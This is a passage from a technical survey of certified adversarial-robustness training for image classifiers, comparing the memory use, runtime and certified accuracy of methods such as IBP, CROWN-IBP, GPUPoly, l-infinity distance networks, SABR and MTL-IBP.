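| 7-layer convolutional, Tiny ImageNet | 4.2 GB, 57 s | 7.1 GB, 112 s | out of memory | 10.6 GB, 163 s |
| Wide residual, Tiny ImageNet | 10.9 GB, 133 s | 24.1 GB, 408 s | out of memory | 39.1 GB, 636 s |

Across all the networks compared, training with loss fusion used 2.3 to 4.2 times as much memory as ordinary training and took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long. The ratios were similar for 10 and 200 classes, as expected from the theory. Without fusion, none of the networks fitted in memory on Tiny ImageNet. With it, the wide residual network still used about 0.4 GB per image. A 224×224 image would need roughly 5 GB with the same layers.

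CROWN-IBP reduced robust error relative to IBP, but by less on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which is an easier dataset. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust error fell by two to three percentage points for each of four architectures. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, it fell by 0.7 to 1.4 points, and the best network had 84.14% robust error and 72.18% clean error. On ImageNet shrunk to 64×64 pixels, a wide residual network had 91.27% robust error and 83.77% clean error at 1/255. Its certified accuracy was 8.73%, compared with the 6.13% that Gowal and colleagues had reached with IBP, but the clean error hardly changed.

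### When tighter bounds train worse networks

CROWN-IBP and loss fusion are both based on the assumption that a tighter bound helps training, at least early on. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this by training the same networks with five relaxations, each used from start to finish. They measured tightness on a normally trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The last two columns show certified accuracy after training.

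| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox (intervals only at unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP without the switch to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The loosest relaxation gave the best result on both datasets. With a perfect optimiser, IBP could not beat hBox, because hBox is always at least as tight and can certify any network that IBP can. The problem must therefore be in how gradient descent searches for the weights, and Jovanović and colleagues identified two properties of the loss that make this search harder.

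One problem is that CROWN's bounds can change discontinuously with the weights. Take a network with one weight w whose output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1]. The ReLU's input lies between w − 1 and w + 1. If w is slightly negative, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1. If w is slightly positive, the slope is 1 and the lower bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero, although the true minimum stays at 1. The gradient on either side of zero does not reflect this drop. IBP and Wong and Kolter's relaxation avoid such jumps because their lines change gradually as a unit becomes stable.

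The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along a straight line, IBP's bound is piecewise linear in δ. The linear relaxations divide by u − ℓ at every unstable ReLU, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the degree can reach 60,000 for CROWN and about 20,000 for CROWN-IBP. These are worst-case limits, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

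The two properties fit the results, but it is hard to show that they cause the results. Jovanović and colleagues modified the relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but each change tended to make something else worse, and none of the modified relaxations outperformed IBP. Their main tests also used only large radii, and they acknowledge that the full CROWN-IBP method, with its switch to intervals, can often beat IBP.

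### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima in the loss are the problem, removing them should let the tighter bounds outperform the looser ones. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over weights with a little Gaussian noise added. (Randomised smoothing, by contrast, adds noise to the input image.) They proved that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere, under a mild condition on how fast the original loss grows. On a small network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

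The average cannot be computed exactly, but two methods estimate it. The first, PGPE, adds and subtracts random changes to the weights, compares the two losses for each change, and combines the changes into an estimated gradient. It used 256 samples per step. Because it never differentiates the bound, it also works with α-CROWN and other bounds that have no usable gradient. The second, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at two noisy copies of the weights. It only doubles the computation and is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but it can miss jumps in the loss, because the gradient on either side of a jump does not include the jump itself.

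Balauca and colleagues certified every network with the same complete verifier, so a loose certificate could not explain the differences. They used DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN. These are the certified accuracies for a small three-layer convolutional network:

| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP with PGPE | CROWN with PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
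| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, CROWN beat IBP in every row, which supports the explanation of Jovanović and colleagues. But at the two larger radii, ordinary IBP training did better than any smoothed method. Balauca and colleagues suggest that training at large radii needs the stronger restriction on the weights that loose bounds impose.

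RGS made it possible to train somewhat larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network with 281,000 parameters reached 45.36% certified accuracy with IBP, 53.16% with CROWN and 54.91% with CROWN and RGS. Most of the improvement over IBP came from CROWN's tight bound alone, so the paradox does not hold for every network and radius. On the same network, MTL-IBP, a later method that combines interval bounds with adversarial attacks, reached 53.81%.

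Full CROWN still limits the size of the network. Widening the five-layer network to 1.25 million parameters raised the result with RGS to 59.34%, but Balauca and colleagues could not train the seven-layer, 17.2-million-parameter network that the leading methods use, because computing CROWN's bounds for it took too many resources. MTL-IBP reached 63.24% on that network. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, CROWN with RGS had the highest certified accuracy on the five-layer network, at 19.73%, while MTL-IBP reached 27.73% on the seven-layer one.

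## Fully connected and convolutional networks compared

The estimates of CROWN's memory use so far count every zero as a stored value. In a convolutional network, most of the values are zeros because each unit depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. The same bounding method can therefore need very different amounts of memory on convolutional and fully connected networks.

### Weights in one, activations in the other

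Fully connected and convolutional layers already differ in memory use in ordinary training. The table gives the storage for a single first layer on a 224×224 colour image. The third column assumes Adam, a common optimiser, which stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight.

| First layer | Weights | Weights and optimiser state | Outputs for one image | Outputs for 256 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
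| Fully connected, 1,000 units | 150.5 million (602 MB) | 2.4 GB | 1,000 (4 KB) | 1 MB |
| Convolutional, 3×3, 64 channels | 1,728 (7 KB) | 28 KB | 3.2 million (12.8 MB) | 3.3 GB |

The whole batch shares one copy of the fully connected layer's weights, while each image needs its own activations, so the convolutional layer uses less memory for batches of up to about 187 images.

Interval bound propagation widens this difference. It stores three sets of activations instead of one, so the convolutional layer needs 9.9 GB for 256 images. The fully connected layer needs little extra memory beyond 0.6 GB for the absolute values of its weights.

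Most of the convolutional networks in this field end in fully connected layers, so they have both problems. In the large CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues trained, the last feature maps hold 4,096 values, and the next layer has 512 units. The weight matrix between them contains 2.1 million of the network's 2.5 million weights. If the same layers were used on 224×224 images, that matrix would contain 103 million weights.

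### Rows that cover only a patch

Linear bounds limit each unit's value in terms of the units in an earlier layer. Their weights form a matrix with one row for each bounded unit and one column for each earlier unit. Any entry can be non-zero in a fully connected network, but in a convolutional network, a row can have non-zero entries only inside the unit's receptive field, the block of the earlier layer that can influence it.

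Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, give a rule for the side of this block. It starts at 1, and each step back through a convolution changes it to

new side = (old side − 1) × stride + kernel side,

where the stride is the distance the kernel moves between neighbouring outputs. With 3×3 kernels and a stride of 1, the side grows from 1 to 3, 5, 7 and so on. The block always includes every channel. The table applies the rule to a unit in the middle of the image, in a network with 64 channels in each layer.

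| Layers back | Block | Non-zero entries in the row | Share of the row, 32×32 map | Share of the row, 224×224 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×3×64 | 576 | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 5×5×64 | 1,600 | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 9×9×64 | 5,184 | 7.9% | 0.16% |
| 8 | 17×17×64 | 18,496 | 28% | 0.58% |
| 15 | 31×31×64 | 61,504 | 94% | 1.9% |

On CIFAR-10 images, the memory saving is almost gone after 15 layers. It disappears much sooner in networks that shrink their feature maps. With a stride of 2, the side of the receptive field grows from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and 31, so four layers cover nearly the whole image.

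For a fixed set of convolutional layers, doubling the side of the image quadruples the number of rows in the matrix, but the number of non-zero entries in each row stays the same. A program that stores only those entries therefore needs four times as much memory instead of 16 times. For two layers that are two convolutions apart, the matrix takes 0.42 GB instead of 17 GB on a 32×32 image, and 21 GB instead of 41 TB on a 224×224 image. Even the 21 GB covers only one image and one pair of layers, and it would rise to as much as 238 GB with eight convolutions between them.

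CROWN-IBP does not benefit from these zeros. Its K rows start at the logits. The final fully connected layers connect each logit to every position in the last feature map, so the rows are full from there on. The saving applies only to the rows for hidden units, which CROWN-IBP does not compute.

Early programs did not use this structure. According to a list in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, the original code for CROWN and for Fast-Lin, a method equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound, handled only fully connected networks and ran on CPUs. To apply it to a convolutional network, users had to write out each convolution as a full matrix. Moving to GPUs did not solve the memory problem. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021), CROWN needs more than 12 GB of memory to verify a single CIFAR-10 image on a small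 four-layer convolutional network.

### CNN-Cert and its speed-ups

Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *CNN-Cert*, derived the bounds directly for convolutions. CNN-Cert is a verification method, so it certifies networks after training. It works back through the network as CROWN does:

1. It bounds every ReLU, or other activation function, between two lines.
2. It substitutes the lines into the next convolution. The result is again a convolution, but its weights differ from position to position because the slopes of the lines do.
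3. It combines this with the convolution before it, which gives one convolution with a larger kernel. Two 3×3 kernels make a 5×5 kernel.
4. It repeats these steps until the bound is a single convolution applied to the input image.

The kernel in step 4 is the receptive field, so the program never handles the zeros outside it. Boopathy and colleagues also derived rules for max pooling, batch normalisation and skip connections. CNN-Cert finds the largest radius it can certify by raising ε after each success and lowering it after each failure.

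Boopathy and colleagues give a running time of O(r²m⁶k⁴n³) for a convolutional network with m layers, n filters of side k per layer and an input image of side r, compared with O(r⁶m²n³) for the equivalent fully connected network. Ignoring constant factors, the convolutional running time is shorter by a factor of (r/(mk))⁴. On MNIST with 3×3 kernels, this factor is about 30 for four layers and less than 2 for eight. On a 224×224 image, it would be about 7,600 for eight layers. The advantage disappears when mk is about as large as r, which is roughly when the receptive field fills the image.

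They measured the speed-up for ℓ∞ perturbations on normally trained networks, averaging over ten test images. The baselines were Fast-Lin with full matrices and their own version of Fast-Lin with sparse matrices, which skip zeros but store the position of every remaining entry.

| Network | Hidden units | CNN-Cert, time per image | Speed-up over full matrices | Speed-up over sparse matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
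| MNIST, 2 layers, 5 filters | 3,380 | 0.06 s | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 5 filters | 8,680 | 2.3 s | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 5 filters | 14,560 | 14 s | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 20 filters | 58,240 | 422 s | – | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, 10 filters | 29,360 | 21 s | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 20 filters | 76,400 | 432 s | – | 0.7 |

The advantage over full matrices shrinks with depth, but more slowly than the formula predicts. On the largest networks, CNN-Cert was slower than plain sparse matrices. Much of the benefit therefore comes from skipping zeros, which a general-purpose sparse library can also do.

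CNN-Cert certified radii 11% to 36% larger than Fast-Lin did because it uses a separately chosen lower line for each ReLU, as CROWN does, not because of how it treats convolutions. Methods that use the same lines produce the same certificates. On an eight-layer MNIST network, CNN-Cert and CROWN both certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0237, but CNN-Cert took 18 seconds and CROWN took 208. This is the cleanest comparison of the two representations because the network, relaxation and images are the same.

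The running time is still far too long for training. Certifying a seven-layer network on Tiny ImageNet took about an hour and a half per image and gave an average certified radius of 0.0003. Certified training on that dataset usually targets a radius of at least 1/255, or 0.0039.

### Storing only the block

GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues' verifier, uses the same structure on a graphics card and computes the same bounds as CROWN. For each unit, it stores the coefficients inside the receptive field as a small full block and records the block's position in the earlier layer. This is faster than a general sparse format because graphics cards multiply full blocks quickly but handle scattered non-zero entries badly. In a residual network, GPUPoly processes the two branches separately and adds the blocks where the branches meet.

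GPUPoly saves memory in two further ways. It first estimates every unit's bounds with intervals and drops the row of any ReLU that these bounds show to be stable, since tighter bounds would not improve the relaxation. If the remaining rows do not fit on the GPU, it processes them in groups. However, GPUPoly also stores each coefficient as a small interval, which doubles the memory but prevents rounding errors from producing a false certificate.

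Müller and colleagues report that standard implementations of these bounds, including the 2020 version of auto_LiRPA, run out of memory on networks of about 170,000 units. GPUPoly handled a residual network with 967,000 units on one 16 GB GPU. The paper does not give the memory used for each network. The next table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results. DiffAI is the bound-based training method of Mirman, Gehr and Vechev.

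| Network | Units | Training | ε | Correctly classified images | Certified, CROWN-IBP bound | Certified, GPUPoly | GPUPoly, median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 230,000 | CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 4,540 of 10,000 | 3,289 | 3,298 | 3.8 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 of 1,000 | 0 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 of 1,000 | 138 | 268 | 17 ms |
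| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 of 1,000 | 126 | 229 | 35 ms |

The full bound certifies only nine more images than the CROWN-IBP bound on the network trained with CROWN-IBP, but many more on the other networks. The two ResNet18 rows show that training greatly affects the resources needed. The DiffAI network has so few unstable ReLUs that GPUPoly can usually stop early, and GPUPoly finishes more than 20,000 times faster on it than on the other ResNet18, despite the larger radius.

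The "patches" option in the auto_LiRPA library stores one block of coefficients for each unit instead of a full row, so the estimates above apply to it.

These savings carry over only partly to training, because a training program must either keep all the rows for the backward pass or recompute them. Müller and colleagues suggest that GPUPoly could help robust training but did not train any networks with it.

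### The same verifier on two architectures

Müller and colleagues used GPUPoly to check two six-layer MNIST networks with ordinary training at ε = 8/255, which allows a fairly direct comparison of architectures. The fully connected network, with 3,010 units, has 72.9% certified accuracy, and the convolutional one, with 88,000 units, has 88.9%. Because the networks differ greatly in size, the 16-point gap is not due to convolution alone. Verifying the convolutional network also took about 30 times as long, with a median of 266 ms compared with 9 ms.

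### Networks built from distances

The strongest fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 use a different kind of unit. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum with a distance. (Bohang Zhang led this work, and Huan Zhang led the work on CROWN-IBP.) A unit with weights w and bias b computes

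output = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

which is the largest difference between any input and its weight, plus a constant. For inputs (2, 2) and weights (1, 4), the differences are 1 and 2, so the output is 2 + b. If each input moves by at most 0.1, each difference also moves by at most 0.1, and so does the output. An ordinary unit with two weights of 1 could move by 0.2, and one with thousands of inputs could move by thousands of times ε.

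The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. Every layer of distance units has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so the whole network does too. A perturbation of size ε can therefore lower the correct logit by at most ε and raise any other logit by at most ε. The prediction cannot change if the correct logit exceeds every other logit by more than 2ε, which can be checked in a single forward pass.

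The CIFAR-10 network has six layers, with 5,120 units in each hidden layer. Its 121 million weights take 1.9 GB with their gradients and Adam's averages, but its hidden outputs take only about 100 KB per image. On 224×224 images, the same network would have 876 million weights and need 14 GB. Memory grows only about sevenfold while the number of pixels grows 49-fold, because only the first matrix depends on the image size. The program must also avoid storing every difference between an input and a weight, which would take about 54 GB for one hidden layer and a batch of 512.

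Training the ℓ∞-distance network took 19.7 seconds per epoch on one RTX 3090 card, compared with 17.4 for convolutional IBP and 43.3 for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion. The network is difficult to train because only the input that differs most from its weight affects a unit's output, so only one weight per unit receives a gradient for each image. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained it directly, less than 1% of the weights changed in an epoch. They therefore began with the ℓp distance at p = 8, where every input affects the output. They raised p to 1,000 during training and switched to the ℓ∞ distance for the last epochs.

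Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, found a flaw in this schedule. An ℓp layer with d inputs can multiply an ℓ∞ distance by d^(1/p), and these factors multiply across layers. At p = 8, the six-layer network can multiply a distance by up to 568, so a large margin early in training is almost no evidence of robustness. The original loss had a target margin of 80/255, five times what a certificate at 8/255 requires, but only 1.62% of the training images reached it. They replaced this loss with a mixture of cross-entropy and a second loss that targets the margin needed for the certificate and ignores misclassified images. Cross-entropy dominates while p is small, and the second loss takes over as p grows.

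### Certified accuracy at the same radius

The table compares both versions of the distance network with the convolutional IBP networks of Shi and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Each cell lists clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| ε (ℓ∞) | Convolutional, IBP | Distance network, original loss | Distance network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 66.84%, 52.85% | 60.33%, 50.94% | 60.61%, 54.12% |
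| 8/255 | 48.94%, 34.97% | 56.80%, 33.30% | 54.30%, 40.06% |
| 16/255 | 36.65%, 24.48% | 55.05%, 19.28% | 48.50%, 29.04% |

The last two columns use the same architecture and certificate, so they are a controlled comparison of training methods. The new loss adds 6.8 points at 8/255, more than the 5.1-point gap between the improved distance network and the convolutional one, and it reverses their order. An architecture can therefore look worse than another only because nobody has yet found a good way to train it.

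The results show that a fully connected network can beat convolutional IBP at large radii. The lead has lasted at 8/255, where the convolutional network in the 2026 verification benchmark has 35.49% certified accuracy. The results do not show that full connectivity helps, because the distance networks also differ from the convolutional ones in what each unit computes, the loss, the certificate and the number of weights.

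At 2/255 the lead is only 1.3 points, a difference that tuning can easily produce. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that retuned existing methods, raised convolutional IBP at this radius from 52.85% to 55.99%, with up to 1,000 seconds of verification per image. Newer convolutional methods reach about 66%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues expected distance networks to do best at large radii, because a strict sensitivity limit helps little when ε is tiny.

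The type of unit probably matters more than full connectivity. GroupSort networks are also fully connected with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but they use weighted sums with restricted weights and sort the results. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the GroupSort network has 2.0% certified accuracy, compared with 92.64% for the distance network, though the distance network needs almost 30 times as many operations. This gap has some theoretical basis. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that a two-layer distance network can represent every Boolean function exactly, while shallow GroupSort networks cannot. It also introduces SortNet, which includes both designs as special cases and achieves higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks.

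Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that if training images of different classes are always more than 2r apart in the ℓ∞ norm, a two-layer distance network with one hidden unit per image can certify all of them at radius r. Each hidden unit measures the distance to one stored image, so the network is a nearest-neighbour classifier. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times 8/255. They contrast this with other researchers' proof that IBP cannot fully certify any conventional network on a certain dataset of three points. However, the distance network memorises its training data, and the theorem gives no guarantee for new images.

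Other experiments better separate the effects of method and architecture. Kaulen and colleagues trained one seven-layer convolutional architecture with four methods and tuned each one, so differences in the results come from the methods and the tuning. For architecture, the best evidence is a set of Tiny ImageNet networks trained with CROWN-IBP and loss fusion at 1/255. Certified accuracy was 12.69% for a plain seven-layer network, 13.05% for a ResNeXt, 14.56% for a DenseNet and 15.86% for a wide residual network. All four are convolutional, so they show only how design affects accuracy among convolutional networks.

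Zhang, Cai and colleagues reached 16.31% on the same task with distance layers followed by two ordinary fully connected layers, which they certified with intervals. A forward pass took 156 million operations, compared with 5.2 billion for the wide residual network, but clean accuracy was six points lower. Every distance network in these experiments was fully connected, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest designing better architectures for images as a next step.

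## Training on part of the perturbation region with SABR and MTL-IBP

The convolutional methods that lead at small radii still use interval bound propagation (IBP), but they combine it with an adversarial attack instead of training only on intervals for the whole perturbation region. This makes training less restrictive and leaves more of the certification work until after training.

### A small box around a damaging point

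Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions. (Mark Niklas Müller led this work, and a different Müller led the work on GPUPoly.) For each training image, the program takes four steps:

1. It runs a PGD attack inside the full region and keeps the point with the highest loss.
2. It chooses a smaller box of radius τε, where τ is a fixed ratio between 0 and 1.
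3. It centres the box on the attack point, moving the centre inwards if the box would stick out of the full region.
4. It sends the box through the network with IBP and computes the loss from the resulting limits on the margins.

Suppose an input value is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, so the full region covers 0.4 to 0.6. With τ = 0.2, the box has a radius of 0.02. If the attack pushes the value to 0.6, the box's centre moves back to 0.58, so the box covers 0.56 to 0.6. Setting τ to 1 gives ordinary IBP, and 0 gives adversarial training.

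Halving the box more than halves the width of the output intervals. In trained networks, most ReLU inputs are negative, so a narrow interval often lies entirely below zero and the ReLU maps it to zero. For example, an interval centred on −1 with radius 2 runs from −3 to 1, and the ReLU's output lies in [0, 1]. Doubling the radius to 4 gives an interval from −5 to 3, and the output lies in [0, 3], which is three times as wide. Müller and colleagues proved that the average output width grows faster than the input width whenever the centres are skewed towards negative values. Most linear and convolutional layers in their networks also widened the box by a factor of 10 to 100, so any reduction in width at the input is multiplied at each of these layers.

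They counted active and unstable ReLUs in networks trained on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 2/255:

| Training | ReLUs active at a single point | ReLUs unstable over the full region |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 3.67% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 65.5% |

SABR keeps nearly as many units active as adversarial training does, but few enough of them are unstable for a verifier to handle. At this radius, SABR reached 79.24% clean accuracy and 62.84% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for Shi and colleagues' version of IBP. Part of the gain in certified accuracy comes from better tuning and a stronger verifier, which later raised IBP to 55.99%. At 8/255, SABR's certified accuracy was 35.13%, almost the same as IBP's 34.97%, although its clean accuracy was 3.4 points higher.

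### Mixing two losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, found that the small box was unnecessary. Their method, MTL-IBP, runs IBP on the full region and averages two losses:

loss = α × (loss from the interval limits) + (1 − α) × (loss at the attack point).

MTL stands for multi-task learning, because the network learns to resist attacks and to be verifiable at the same time. MTL-IBP has two variants. CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses.

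The same α has a different effect in MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP. For a two-class problem with a loss of 0.5 at the attack point and an interval loss of 20, α = 0.01 gives a combined loss of 0.695 for MTL-IBP, 0.585 for CC-IBP and 0.519 for Exp-IBP. Exp-IBP therefore needs a larger α to give the intervals the same influence.

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if changing a single parameter can move it continuously from the adversarial loss to the interval loss. SABR also meets this definition, with τ as the parameter. On Tiny ImageNet, all four methods reached similar accuracies after careful tuning, so being able to adjust the balance between the two losses seems to matter more than the exact formula.

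Researchers had already used this average in 2021, with α fixed at 0.5, as a baseline inside a more complicated training procedure. They certified 26.22% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 using interval bounds. With the same α and the same kind of certificate, De Palma and colleagues reached 34.61%, which they attribute partly to the initialisation and penalties that Shi and colleagues had developed in the meantime.

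The best balance depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP worked best with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255 and with α around 0.5 at 8/255. The best α was not always the one that brought the training loss closest to the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues estimated the worst-case loss on 100 held-out images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on every margin. The best networks had training losses above this estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

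### Certificates from a separate verifier

Neither method's training loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the two-class example, the CC-IBP and Exp-IBP losses are both below log 2 (about 0.69), and a true upper bound that low would certify the image. But the intervals guarantee only that the margin is above −20. SABR's box gives no guarantee for the rest of the region, and covering a whole CIFAR-10 region would take 10³⁰⁷² boxes with τ = 0.1.

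The certificate comes from a verifier that checks the full region after training. It is as valid as any other certificate, because the verifier's proof does not depend on how the network was trained. However, certified accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the verifier. For an MTL-IBP network at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 51.35% with CROWN's bounds and 63.24% with branch and bound.

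Müller and colleagues trained networks with τ from 1 down to 0.0125 and checked each with several verifiers. At τ = 1, the choice of verifier hardly mattered. As τ shrank, the accuracy certified with intervals fell quickly. The accuracy certified with branch and bound rose at first because the networks became more accurate, then fell once they became too hard to verify.

### Attack steps add time, not memory

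As in adversarial training, each attack step frees its activations before the next one begins. Training keeps only the perturbed image and treats it as fixed, so the weight update does not backpropagate through the attack. The update needs stored values from about three passes. MTL-IBP uses one pass at the attack point and two for the interval centres and radii. SABR uses two interval passes and usually one on the clean images to set the batch normalisation. Both methods therefore need about as much memory as IBP, and their memory use still grows linearly with the stored activations.

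The number of attack steps M affects only the training time. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) estimate that SABR and MTL-IBP take M + 2 times as long per batch as ordinary training, while IBP takes twice as long. With eight steps, SABR and MTL-IBP therefore take about five times as long as IBP. With a single step, which De Palma and colleagues used for everything except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they take 1.5 times as long as IBP.

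Most of this research uses CNN7, a network with five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The table estimates the memory it needs for a batch of 128 images, with the same layers at every image size. The estimates assume the Adam optimiser and leave out the extra copies that batch normalisation and the software keep.

| Image size | Hidden units | Three sets of activations | First fully connected matrix, with optimiser state |
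|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 230,000 | 0.35 GB | 0.27 GB |
| 64×64 | 918,000 | 1.4 GB | 1.1 GB |
| 224×224 | 11.2 million | 17 GB | 13 GB |

Both parts grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Even at 224×224, the total of about 30 GB would fit on one large graphics card.

### Tightness, width and depth

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied why relying less on interval bounds in training can give better networks. They defined tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains all the network's true outputs, divided by the width of the box IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its bounds are too loose to be of much use.

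For a network of two linear layers, the smallest box has radius |W₂W₁|ε and IBP's box has radius |W₂||W₁|ε. Suppose two hidden units both copy the input x, and the output is the first minus half the second. The output is 0.5x, so its true radius is 0.5ε. IBP adds the two units' contributions, ε and 0.5ε, and gets 1.5ε, so the tightness is one third.

IBP is exact only if such cancellations never happen, which requires all paths from a given input to a given output to have the same sign. In a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, training can then freely choose the signs of only 19 of the 100 combined weights. Mao and colleagues see this restriction as an explanation for IBP's loss of clean accuracy.

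For ReLU networks, they measured tightness for perturbations too small to switch any unit on or off. Their theory and experiments gave a consistent picture:

- Before training, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.
- IBP training raises it almost to 1.
- SABR and MTL-IBP raise it less, depending on the size of the box or the weight of the interval loss, and produce better networks.
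- Adversarial training hardly raises it at all.

Robustness therefore does not require very tight intervals if a stronger verifier checks the network. Width also has a different effect after training than before it. A trained network needs enough width to have tight bounds, because squeezing values into fewer dimensions makes box bounds imprecise. In the experiments, widening networks improved the best certified accuracies, but deepening them did not.

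Doubling the number of filters in CNN7 uses more memory because it doubles the activations of the convolutional layers and raises the number of weights from about 17 million to 35 million on CIFAR-10. The gains for SABR are small by comparison. With double width, its certified accuracy was 63.28% at 2/255, up from 62.84% in the original paper, and 21.36% on Tiny ImageNet, up from 20.46%. Kaulen and colleagues also found that more than half of the best SABR networks in their comparison had the standard width, although they used a shorter time limit for verification, which may favour smaller networks.

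### Four methods after thorough tuning

Comparisons between methods are only fair if researchers tune each one equally well. *CTBENCH* put the main methods in one library with the same schedules and verifier, and almost all of them beat their published results. The newer methods' lead shrank. At 8/255, for example, MTL-IBP's advantage over IBP in certified accuracy fell from 0.47 points to 0.13. The certified networks also tended to make the same mistakes.

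Kaulen and colleagues objected that even this benchmark compared one network per method and tuned for certified accuracy, often lowering clean accuracy. They looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on one of these accuracies without doing worse on the other. An automatic search tried 300 settings per method on each benchmark, all with CNN7. They guided it with verifiers that need little compute, then checked the best networks with α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

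The table gives the two ends of each front next to the earlier results. Each cell lists clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | *CTBENCH* | Highest clean accuracy | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49%, 55.99% | 75.26%, 54.29% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60%, 57.11% | 79.49%, 54.13% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
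| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86%, 63.61% | 83.10%, 60.03% | 79.90%, 64.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% | 81.54%, 62.82% | 79.10%, 64.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51%, 35.28% | 62.20%, 28.33% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25%, 32.59% | 61.43%, 28.72% | 49.73%, 34.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71%, 35.34% | 59.12%, 28.68% | 54.93%, 34.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28%, 35.41% | 58.82%, 32.55% | 51.87%, 35.74% |
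| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77%, 19.82% | 34.24%, 20.79% | 31.92%, 21.82% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44%, 22.14% | 32.38%, 20.71% | 30.82%, 22.20% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58%, 20.96% | 42.27%, 23.13% | 40.61%, 28.86% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.80%, 30.45% | 39.75%, 30.67% |

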